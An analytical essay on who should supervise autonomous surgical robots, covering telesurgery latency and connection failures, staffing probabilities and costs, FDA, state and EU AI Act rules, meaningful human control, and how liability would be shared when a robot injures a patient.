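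The round-trip delay was 20 to 48 milliseconds, depending on the distance, and was not a problem. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations between Asia and the Middle East over a round trip of 28,000 km, with an average delay of 164 milliseconds and no takeovers by the local surgeon. Light needs about 140 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fiber, so better equipment could not shorten the delay much. Equipment matters more over short distances. *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery* cites a delay of 226 milliseconds over 15 km in one trial and 43 milliseconds over 70 km in another, though the two trials may not have measured the same thing.

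During a 164-millisecond delay, an instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels another 1.6 mm. That could matter beside an artery, but a person's reaction time usually adds a longer delay. Delay matters still less when a surgeon only has to look at a paused robot and approve the next cut.

Lost connections are a more serious problem. Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, describe five remote operations between two hospitals 5 km apart in São Paulo. Near the end of a prostate removal, a cable came loose in the patient's hospital and the remote surgeon lost control of the robot. The surgeon at the bedside took over for the last ten minutes. The link between the hospitals had worked throughout, so a better network would not have prevented the failure. In another operation, the power failed briefly, but a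 backup supply kept the robot running.

An autonomous robot's software could run on a computer beside the patient, so the robot could still hold its position or finish a stitch after losing contact with the remote surgeon. But if the robot had stopped because it needed that surgeon, a lost connection would leave the supervisor alone with a half-finished operation.

### Who has to stand beside the patient

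Professional societies have responded to these risks by requiring a second surgeon. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Japan Surgical Society's rules for three kinds of remote surgery. In *telementoring*, a distant surgeon advises a local one by voice and by drawing on the screen. In *telesurgical support*, the two surgeons share control of the robot. In *full telesurgery*, the distant surgeon performs the whole operation and no surgeon is with the patient.

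For telesurgical support, the local surgeon must be board-certified, hold a certificate for operating with the robot, and have done the planned procedure before or had direct instruction in it. The local team must be able to finish without the robot, by keyhole or open surgery. Both hospitals need a clinical engineer who knows the robot. The network and the processing of its signals may add no more than 100 milliseconds of delay. The link between Asia and the Middle East would have exceeded this limit. The guidelines also recommend backup lines from different telecommunications companies. If something goes wrong, the local team decides whether to stop.

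Telementoring is less demanding. Mori and colleagues set no strict limit on delay but cite an American society's recommendation of at most 450 milliseconds. The American College of Surgeons' *Telementoring Checklist* (2026) still requires the local surgeon to be qualified to do the procedure independently. Artifon and colleagues, whose bedside surgeon had to take over, call such a surgeon an "absolute requirement."

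The third arrangement, with a non-surgeon beside the robot and a surgeon far away, is therefore closest to full telesurgery, which Japan does not currently allow. None of the remote operations described above tested this arrangement. They used two surgeons for one patient, so they show that operating remotely need not make surgery worse, but not that it can save a surgeon's time.

The guidelines assume that nobody can continue the operation if the connection fails. An autonomous robot might be able to continue, but that would not help a patient with a torn artery. For now, a distant surgeon would be enough only if the patient could wait for transfer to another hospital, as after an interrupted laser treatment of the eye, or if the supervisor had learned to finish that one operation by hand.

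### When two robots need the surgeon at once

A surgeon who covers several rooms may already be busy when a robot stops. Suppose each of *n* robots needs a surgeon for a share *u* of the time, independently of the others. The chance that one particular robot does not need the surgeon at a given moment is 1 − *u*, and the chance that none of the other *n* − 1 robots does is (1 − *u*)^(*n* − 1). When one robot calls, the chance that at least one other also needs the surgeon is therefore

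1 − (1 − *u*)^(*n* − 1)

| Share of time each robot needs a surgeon | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 52% |

A surgeon could easily spend six minutes of an hour-long operation, or ten percent of it, checking the anatomy before a cut and answering a question or two. At that rate, if one surgeon supervised four robots, more than a quarter of calls would come when another robot also needed the surgeon.

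Most of those clashes would be harmless, because a robot waiting for approval can wait a little longer. Suppose one operation in 200 has an emergency. If the surgeon could never interrupt work with another robot, they would be unavailable for an emergency in about one operation in 740. If only a tenth of that work could not be interrupted, this would fall to about one in 6,700. A hospital should therefore measure how long each robot needs a surgeon without interruption, which matters much more than the total time it needs one.

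Surgeons can also share the calls. When one surgeon covers four robots, that surgeon is needed elsewhere for 27% of calls. If two surgeons share eight robots, both are needed elsewhere for only 15% of calls, and if ten share 40, all ten are needed elsewhere for 0.4%. Few hospitals would have 40 robots running at once, but a remote center could serve many hospitals. This is a good argument for remote surgeons, at least for approving plans and answering questions, but not for emergencies that need someone's hands.

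### Faults that stop every robot

These calculations assume that each robot needs help independently of the others, but several robots can fail at once. A faulty software update might make every robot that runs it misread the same kind of clip, and a network failure or power cut could stop every robot in a hospital.

Suppose that a tenth of each robot's need for a surgeon comes from faults that affect all four robots at once, and that each robot still needs a surgeon 10% of the time in total. The chance of a clash rises only from 27% to about 32%, but the chance that all three of the other robots need the surgeon at the same moment rises from 0.1% to about 10%. A surgeon who can manage two calls by pausing one robot may be unable to manage four.

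Sharing surgeons does not solve this problem. If a bad update stopped all 40 robots covered by a remote center, its ten surgeons could help ten patients and the other 30 would have to wait. A fault that the software does not detect would be worse, because the robots would keep cutting and nobody would call for help.

Hospitals could reduce the risk by installing each update on a few robots first and keeping the others on the older version. They could also allow only one of the four robots to make an irreversible cut at a time. Even without a fault, robots that all start at eight are likely to reach the difficult part of their operations at the same time, so staggering the start times would help.

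### What a second profession would cost

A second profession saves money only if it frees surgeons' time. If a surgeon costs *S* an hour and a supervisor costs *W*, a surgeon beside each robot costs *S* per robot. A supervisor beside each robot, with one surgeon covering *n* rooms, costs *W* + *S*/*n*. The second arrangement is cheaper only if

*W* < *S*(1 − 1/*n*)

With one surgeon for every robot, the right-hand side is zero, so adding a supervisor always costs more. Remote surgery is in this position today because it needs a surgeon at each end. Mori and colleagues add that remote surgery also needs staff and equipment at the remote hospital, and that secure lines with guaranteed capacity are expensive.

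Suppose a surgeon costs $300 an hour and a supervisor $100. If each robot has its own supervisor and one surgeon covers four robots, staffing costs $175 an hour per robot, $125 less than with a surgeon at each one. But if everything else in the operating room costs $2,000 an hour, the saving disappears once waiting for the surgeon adds about three and a half minutes to each hour of surgery. Training the supervisors would also reduce the saving.

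Overlapping surgery gives reason to take those minutes seriously. *Double trouble with double-booking* argues that supporters of the practice count what one surgeon gains and ignore what the two operating rooms lose together. Each operation takes longer and so costs more, and the extra cost can reach $10,000 for a list (one session of several operations). A hospital should likewise judge shared supervision by how many patients it treats across all its operating rooms, not by how many robots one surgeon covers.

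In countries short of surgeons, having one surgeon supervise four robots could free three others to treat patients who would otherwise go without care. The supervising surgeon has to stay free of other work in case one of the four patients begins to bleed.

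## Who the law lets supervise, and who answers for harm

A hospital needs legal permission to put a trained supervisor beside each robot and have one surgeon cover several rooms. In the United States, the FDA authorizes the robot and its labeling, states license the people, and each hospital decides who may use the robot on its patients. Federal device law does not reserve supervising surgical robots for surgeons, but state licensing laws come much closer to doing so.

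### Devices, licenses and hospital privileges

The FDA controls what a manufacturer may sell and claim, but Congress has barred it from interfering with how practitioners use a legally marketed device on their own patients. The agency also does not accredit doctors' training, according to its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. It leaves training to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals, and advises hospitals to check surgeons' credentials and make sure other staff who use the robot are trained.

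Surgical robots are generally prescription devices, which means a licensed practitioner must use them or order their use. The label must name the kind of practitioner, which under federal rules can be a physician, a dentist or any other practitioner whom state law licenses to use or order the device. If a state gave robot supervisors such a license, a manufacturer could name them on the label without a change in federal law.

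The FDA can also restrict a device to people with particular training, as it did with the sedation machine Sedasys. But the statute forbids it to exclude people solely because no recognized medical specialty board has certified them. The FDA could require supervisors of a gallbladder robot to pass a demanding course, but it could not exclude graduates of the course solely because they were not board-certified surgeons. It could still refuse to approve the robot for their use if the manufacturer had not shown that they could supervise it safely.

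Every state forbids practicing medicine without a license, and states generally define medicine broadly enough to include surgery. A robot cannot hold a license, so a licensed person has to be responsible for the operation. Someone who approved the plan and ran the robot with no doctor involved would almost certainly be practicing medicine. It is less clear whether someone who only starts the robot and watches it is performing surgery. The dispute over technicians and the hair transplant robot is about the same question.

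Hospitals add their own conditions. Medicare requires them to list the surgical privileges of everyone who operates and to match those privileges to each person's competence. A hospital can be stricter than its state, so it could refuse to let someone supervise robots even if that person were licensed to do so.

### Where delegation might be enough

Physicians can often delegate medical tasks to people without a medical license. Texas lets a physician delegate any act that a reasonable and prudent physician would consider suitable to delegate, as long as the other person is properly trained, works under supervision and can do it safely. The physician remains responsible for the act. Under existing law, a Texas surgeon might be able to approve the plan for a knee replacement and have a technician watch the robot mill the bone.

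The surgeon would still be taking a risk, because Texas also requires people to perform delegated acts in the customary manner, and there is no customary manner of supervising an autonomous robot. A medical board might decide only after an injury that the surgeon should not have delegated the task. Delegating is much easier to justify for a bone mill, which cuts along a path the surgeon has approved, than for a robot that chooses its own movements near the bile duct.

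Medicare's rules could also limit a surgeon's ability to supervise several rooms at once. Some states require a surgeon to directly supervise certain staff who do surgical tasks. Under the manual for Medicare's hospital inspectors, this means the surgeon must be in the same room, working with the same patient. If inspectors counted watching a robot as one of those tasks, a surgeon in such a state could not cover four robots at once, and delegation would save little of the surgeon's time.

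Medicare has loosened a similar rule for anesthesia. It normally requires a doctor to supervise nurse anesthetists, but since 2001 governors have been able to exempt their states' hospitals after consulting the state medical and nursing boards. About half the states have done so. Medicare could create the same kind of exemption for robots with a good record, so that each state could decide whether to try the new arrangement.

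The table applies these rules to the four jobs of a supervisor. Its answers are inferences from how states regulate other procedures, and they would vary by state.

| Job | What a non-surgeon could probably do under delegation | What would probably need a change of law |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Prepare the plan and confirm that the robot has loaded the right one | Decide alone that the patient should have the operation |
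| Monitoring | Watch the robot and stop it, with a surgeon responsible | Supervise with no doctor responsible for the operation |
| Takeover | Restart the robot, or detach it from the patient | Finish the operation by hand |
| Rescue | Start chest compressions, or press on a bleeding vessel until a surgeon arrives | Repair the vessel as a regular part of the job |

A state that wanted supervisors to work independently would have to define their scope of practice, set an examination and give a board the power to discipline them. That could take a long time. Texas did not license perfusionists until forty years after the first successful operation with a heart-lung machine. Delegation would be quicker, and a hospital could end it immediately if patients were harmed, so it is the better way to start.

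### What the FDA said in 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on September 24, 2026. According to a summary by the insurer Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, robots whose console is outside the operating room, and robotic catheters, though the agency says some of the advice may be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated robots.

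In *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, Kelly (2026) reports that the draft sets out what the agency wants to see on training, labeling, clinical data and technical matters such as delay and the control of instruments. A manufacturer could use this as a starting point for an autonomous robot. But the draft leaves open who may supervise one, because the phrase "qualified practitioner" does not by itself identify a profession and FDA guidance is not binding.

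Industry and patient groups want the FDA's draft guidance changed to narrow its cybersecurity requirements, match other FDA guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

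The FDA held a separate public workshop on autonomous robots on December 2 and 3, 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, health care providers and patients to discuss the benefits and risks of robots that act on their own or are operated from a distance. The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, according to Medmarc. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has authorized more than 50 robotic systems. The workshop was a consultation, so it could not set a rule on who must supervise.

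Agler's August 2026 slides are more informative about how the FDA might treat a supervisor. They list automation bias among the risks of autonomy. To reduce these risks, they suggest laboratory, animal and clinical studies, software checks, and human factors testing, in which typical users try the device under realistic conditions. Of these, human factors testing examines the supervisor most directly.

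The FDA has long advised manufacturers to run human factors tests with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A manufacturer that tested only surgeons would have no results for a new profession, and adding a second group of 15 would cost little compared with a clinical trial. But 15 people are too few to prove that supervision is safe. If one supervisor in ten would make a dangerous mistake, there is still about a 21% chance (0.9^15) that none of the 15 makes it. The agency held a public session in July 2026 on its final guidance about reporting human factors tests, according to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026).

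Agler also warns that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval once it becomes autonomous. Most surgical robots reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Premarket approval requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective, and the FDA can attach conditions on its users. The agency is therefore most likely to specify a supervisor's training when it approves a particular robot.

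In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA suggests oversight that increases with a device's autonomy and the harm its errors could cause. It also suggests stricter controls for devices that patients use themselves, because patients are less likely than clinicians to recognize an error. The same reasoning would justify more alarms and forced pauses on a robot supervised by a technician than on one supervised by a surgeon.

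In the paper, the FDA also asks whether AI systems need additional oversight when they carry out several steps by themselves and leave fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This description fits a robot like SRT-H well, although the paper is not specifically about surgery.

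### State legislatures and medical associations

State laws on medical AI have mostly dealt with uses other than surgery. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care, and Texas required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. In early 2026, Utah instead began a pilot program that lets a company's AI renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorized the system.

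None of these measures covers surgical robots, but they show two ways a state could proceed. It could require a licensed person to review the AI's decisions, as Illinois and Texas do, or waive its rules for a limited trial, as Utah did. A trial would suit robot supervision better, because a state could limit it to one procedure at a few hospitals and collect the evidence needed for a permanent law.

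The American College of Surgeons defines surgery as structurally altering the body by cutting or destroying tissue, whatever the instrument, and wants licensed physicians to perform it. An operation by a robot is clearly surgery under this definition, but it is unclear whether a person who watches the robot is performing that surgery. If a state proposed a license for supervisors, surgeons would probably argue that supervisors do perform surgery, much as ophthalmologists have opposed laser surgery by optometrists.

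The surgeons' society SAGES (2025) argues that regulators designed their device classes for products with fixed functions, so the classes fit badly when a tool contains AI and has some autonomy. The same objection applies to professional licenses. If a state licensed people to supervise "robotic knee replacement", the license might, after a few software updates, cover a robot that does much more by itself.

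### Competence, training and authority in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets rules for human oversight but does not specify which profession must provide it. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. A surgical robot that uses AI would normally count as high-risk. A bone mill that only follows fixed instructions might not count as AI, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

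Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, override its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias and calls for oversight that matches the system's risks and autonomy. A robot that warned its supervisor only after cutting an artery would have trouble meeting these requirements, whether or not the supervisor was a surgeon.

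Article 26 requires hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A trained nurse could meet that standard for a particular robot, while a surgeon who had never studied the robot might not. A technician who had to ask permission before stopping the robot, or whom managers criticized for every needless stop, would have little authority.

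When police or other authorities use AI to identify someone from a distance by face or another physical trait, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It sets no such minimum for medical devices and lets hospitals decide how to organize oversight.

The Act limits that freedom by requiring hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions call for a surgeon, a hospital could not use a technician instead, so the manufacturer may have more influence than the Act over who supervises. National law also determines who may practice medicine, so a supervisor who satisfied Article 26 could still be breaking French or German licensing law.

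As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act applied to surgical robots. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed August 2, 2028. The Commission has also proposed regulating medical devices mainly through their own law, so that the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Articles 14 and 26 may therefore change before they apply to surgical robots, or may not apply to them directly at all.

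### Sharing responsibility

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, who stressed how much autonomous robots still depend on people, describe responsibility for a robotic operation as shared, because the surgeon, support staff, hospital and manufacturer all contribute to the result. This is more realistic than blaming one party. If a knee robot cuts in the wrong place, a nurse may have knocked the tracking marker, the surgeon may have failed to check it, the hospital may have skipped the training, and the manufacturer may have designed a marker that moves too easily.

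When responsibility is shared, however, everyone can avoid blame unless each party's part is clear beforehand. The four jobs help make it clear. The doctor who approved the plan should answer for choosing the wrong operation, and the person watching for ignoring a visible error. The hospital should answer for having nobody available to stop a bleed, and the manufacturer for an error that no reasonable supervisor could have caught.

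Philosophers and engineers have tried to define when a person is really in control of an autonomous machine. They call this *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Tracking* requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the machine's design or use to understand what it can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for it.

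Suppose a gallbladder robot is about to clip the main bile duct by mistake. It fails the tracking condition if it continues even though the duct is much wider than the surgeon's plan assumed. It fails the tracing condition if the supervisor has a stop button but doesn't know what the main bile duct looks like, and nobody else has taken responsibility for that error. The same supervisor could have meaningful control when the robot loses a tracking marker. A surgeon busy with three other robots might have no real control in either case.

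Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues apply meaningful human control to surgery in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), arguing that the form of control should vary with the robot's autonomy and with whether it works on rigid or soft anatomy. Their distinction supports different rules for robots that mill bone and robots that operate on the gallbladder. Meaningful human control does not require the supervisor to be a surgeon, but it rules out a supervisor who is present only so that the hospital can name someone as responsible.

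### Whom the public blames

In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) report the iRobotSurgeon survey, which 2,191 members of the public in 78 countries completed. Each respondent read five invented cases in which a patient was harmed and chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else.

Respondents blamed the surgeon less as the robot made more of the decisions. But some still blamed the surgeon when the robot was fully autonomous and the surgeon had no part in the decision. Respondents did not agree on who was most to blame in that case.

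The survey is a limited guide to what would happen after a real injury. Respondents had to choose the most responsible party, so someone who thought the surgeon deserved 40% of the blame and two others 30% each would have given the same answer as someone who blamed only the surgeon. Courts can divide damages, and they hear evidence about what each party could have done. Blaming a surgeon who made no decision can also be reasonable, because the surgeon may have recommended the robot to the patient.

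Jamjoom and colleagues did not ask about a supervisor who was not a surgeon. The public might blame such a person less, because surgeons have more power and status. It might also blame them more, because a patient's family might think a surgeon would have prevented the injury. A repeat of the survey could test this by changing only the supervisor's profession.

### If the supervisor is not a surgeon

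In an American malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that a professional was less careful than a reasonable member of the same profession would have been, and that this caused the injury. A surgeon who supervised a robot would be compared with other surgeons. A new profession would have no established practice to serve as a standard, so courts would probably rely on licensing rules, training courses and the manufacturer's instructions. If a course taught supervisors to call a surgeon whenever they saw a third structure near the gallbladder, failing to call would be strong evidence of negligence.

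This could leave a patient worse off. Suppose the robot clips the wrong duct, and a surgeon would have recognized the mistake but a well-trained supervisor could not. The patient would probably lose a claim against the supervisor, who met the standard of the new profession. The patient could still argue that the hospital was negligent to run the operation without a surgeon in the room. The hospital would then need evidence that the arrangement was reasonably safe, which is another reason to run a trial before adopting it widely.

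An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. Many American surgeons are not employees of the hospitals where they operate, so a hospital can often avoid paying for a surgeon's mistake. It would usually have to pay for the mistake of a supervisor on its own staff. A hospital that replaced surgeons with lower-paid supervisors might therefore save on salaries but pay more for insurance.

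The surgeon would not escape liability either, at least under delegation. Cosmetic lasers, which nurses and technicians often operate for a doctor, give some idea of the risk. *Increased Risk of Litigation Associated With Laser Surgery by Nonphysician Operators* (Jalian and colleagues, 2014) found 175 American lawsuits over laser injuries to the skin from 1999 to 2012. Nonphysicians had operated the laser in 75 of them (43%). They performed only about a third of laser hair removals but accounted for about three-quarters of the lawsuits over hair removal from 2004 to 2012. An earlier study by the same group found that patients also sued supervising physicians who had not performed the procedure.

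These figures are stronger evidence against weak supervision than against operators who are not physicians. Nearly two-thirds of the cases involving such operators arose outside traditional medical settings, such as in spas, where a doctor may be far away. Lawsuit counts also don't show how often patients are injured. A surgeon who supervised robots from down the corridor would be in a better position than a doctor who supervised a spa in name only, but should still expect to be a defendant.

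A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn about a danger. American courts have traditionally let manufacturers of prescription devices warn the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what they need to know. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. The surgeon in that case had done two operations with the robot under a proctor. His first without one was on an obese patient, although the manufacturer advised against using the robot on such patients. If a supervisor took the surgeon's place, courts might require manufacturers to warn the supervisor directly.

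Autonomy should also make the manufacturer responsible for more of what goes wrong, because its software would make choices that a surgeon used to make. A patient could argue that a design is defective if it depends on a person stopping an error within half a second, since the manufacturer should know that people cannot reliably react that quickly. The American Medical Association also has a policy that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for the system's own failures and should accept it.

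American law, by contrast, could make manufacturers harder to sue just as their robots begin to make more of the decisions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design or labeling of a device that went through premarket approval, unless the manufacturer broke federal rules. Manufacturers of devices cleared as equivalent to older ones have much less protection. If autonomy moves surgical robots into premarket approval, as Agler says it may, injured patients would have more reason to sue the hospital, the surgeon and the supervisor.

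Patients in the EU will find it easier to hold the manufacturer liable. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one if the patient shows that it is likely. This would help a patient who knew that a robot had cut the wrong duct but could not explain how its neural network had made the mistake.

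### Whether a lower-paid supervisor would take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes an operator who has only limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the manufacturer and the technology. Jamjoom and colleagues think their results give reason to worry that surgeons could end up in this position.

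A person monitoring an automated system can be prosecuted when it causes harm, even if the company that developed it is not. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

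Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. A hospital that left one person to watch a reliable robot for hours without relief would risk the same failure.

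A surgical supervisor could take the blame even for errors that nobody could have stopped. Let *q* be the share of a robot's dangerous errors that appear early enough for someone to stop them, and *d* the share of those that the supervisor catches. The supervisor prevents *qd* of the errors, so 1 − *qd* still injure patients. Only *q*(1 − *d*) were both stoppable and missed. The share of the remaining injuries that the supervisor could have prevented is therefore

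*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

| Dangerous errors that anyone could stop in time | Supervisor catches half of those | Supervisor catches 90% of those |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% of injuries were preventable | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% |

Even if 80% of errors are stoppable and a supervisor catches nine in ten of those, the supervisor could have prevented fewer than a third of the remaining injuries. Any particular injury is less likely to be the supervisor's fault when the supervisor is better at catching errors. Missing a stoppable error is not necessarily negligent, because careful people miss some. A hospital that disciplined the supervisor after every injury would mostly be punishing people for injuries they could not have prevented.

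A low-paid supervisor would rarely pay damages personally, because injured patients usually seek money from hospitals, insurers and manufacturers, which can afford to pay. But a supervisor could lose a job or a license, or face prosecution as Vasquez did. Supervisors would have less money for lawyers than surgeons do, and a new profession would lack the established associations and insurers that defend surgeons. The hospital could reduce this imbalance by agreeing in its contract to pay for the supervisor's legal defense and to separate safety investigations from discipline.

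The robot's records would help show what the supervisor could have done. They should include the video, the alarms, the robot's planned movements and when the supervisor pressed stop. The EU's AI Act requires organizations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a patient with a damaged bile duct may not sue until much later. Hospitals should keep the records for as long as a patient can bring a claim. The manufacturer should not be the only party that can read them, because it has an interest in what they show.

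Investigators also need to guard against hindsight bias, because an error looks obvious to someone who knows it injured a patient. They could mix the recording with others from uneventful operations and show the set to several trained supervisors who do not know which patient was harmed. If most of them failed to stop the robot in time, it would be hard to argue that the supervisor on duty had been careless.
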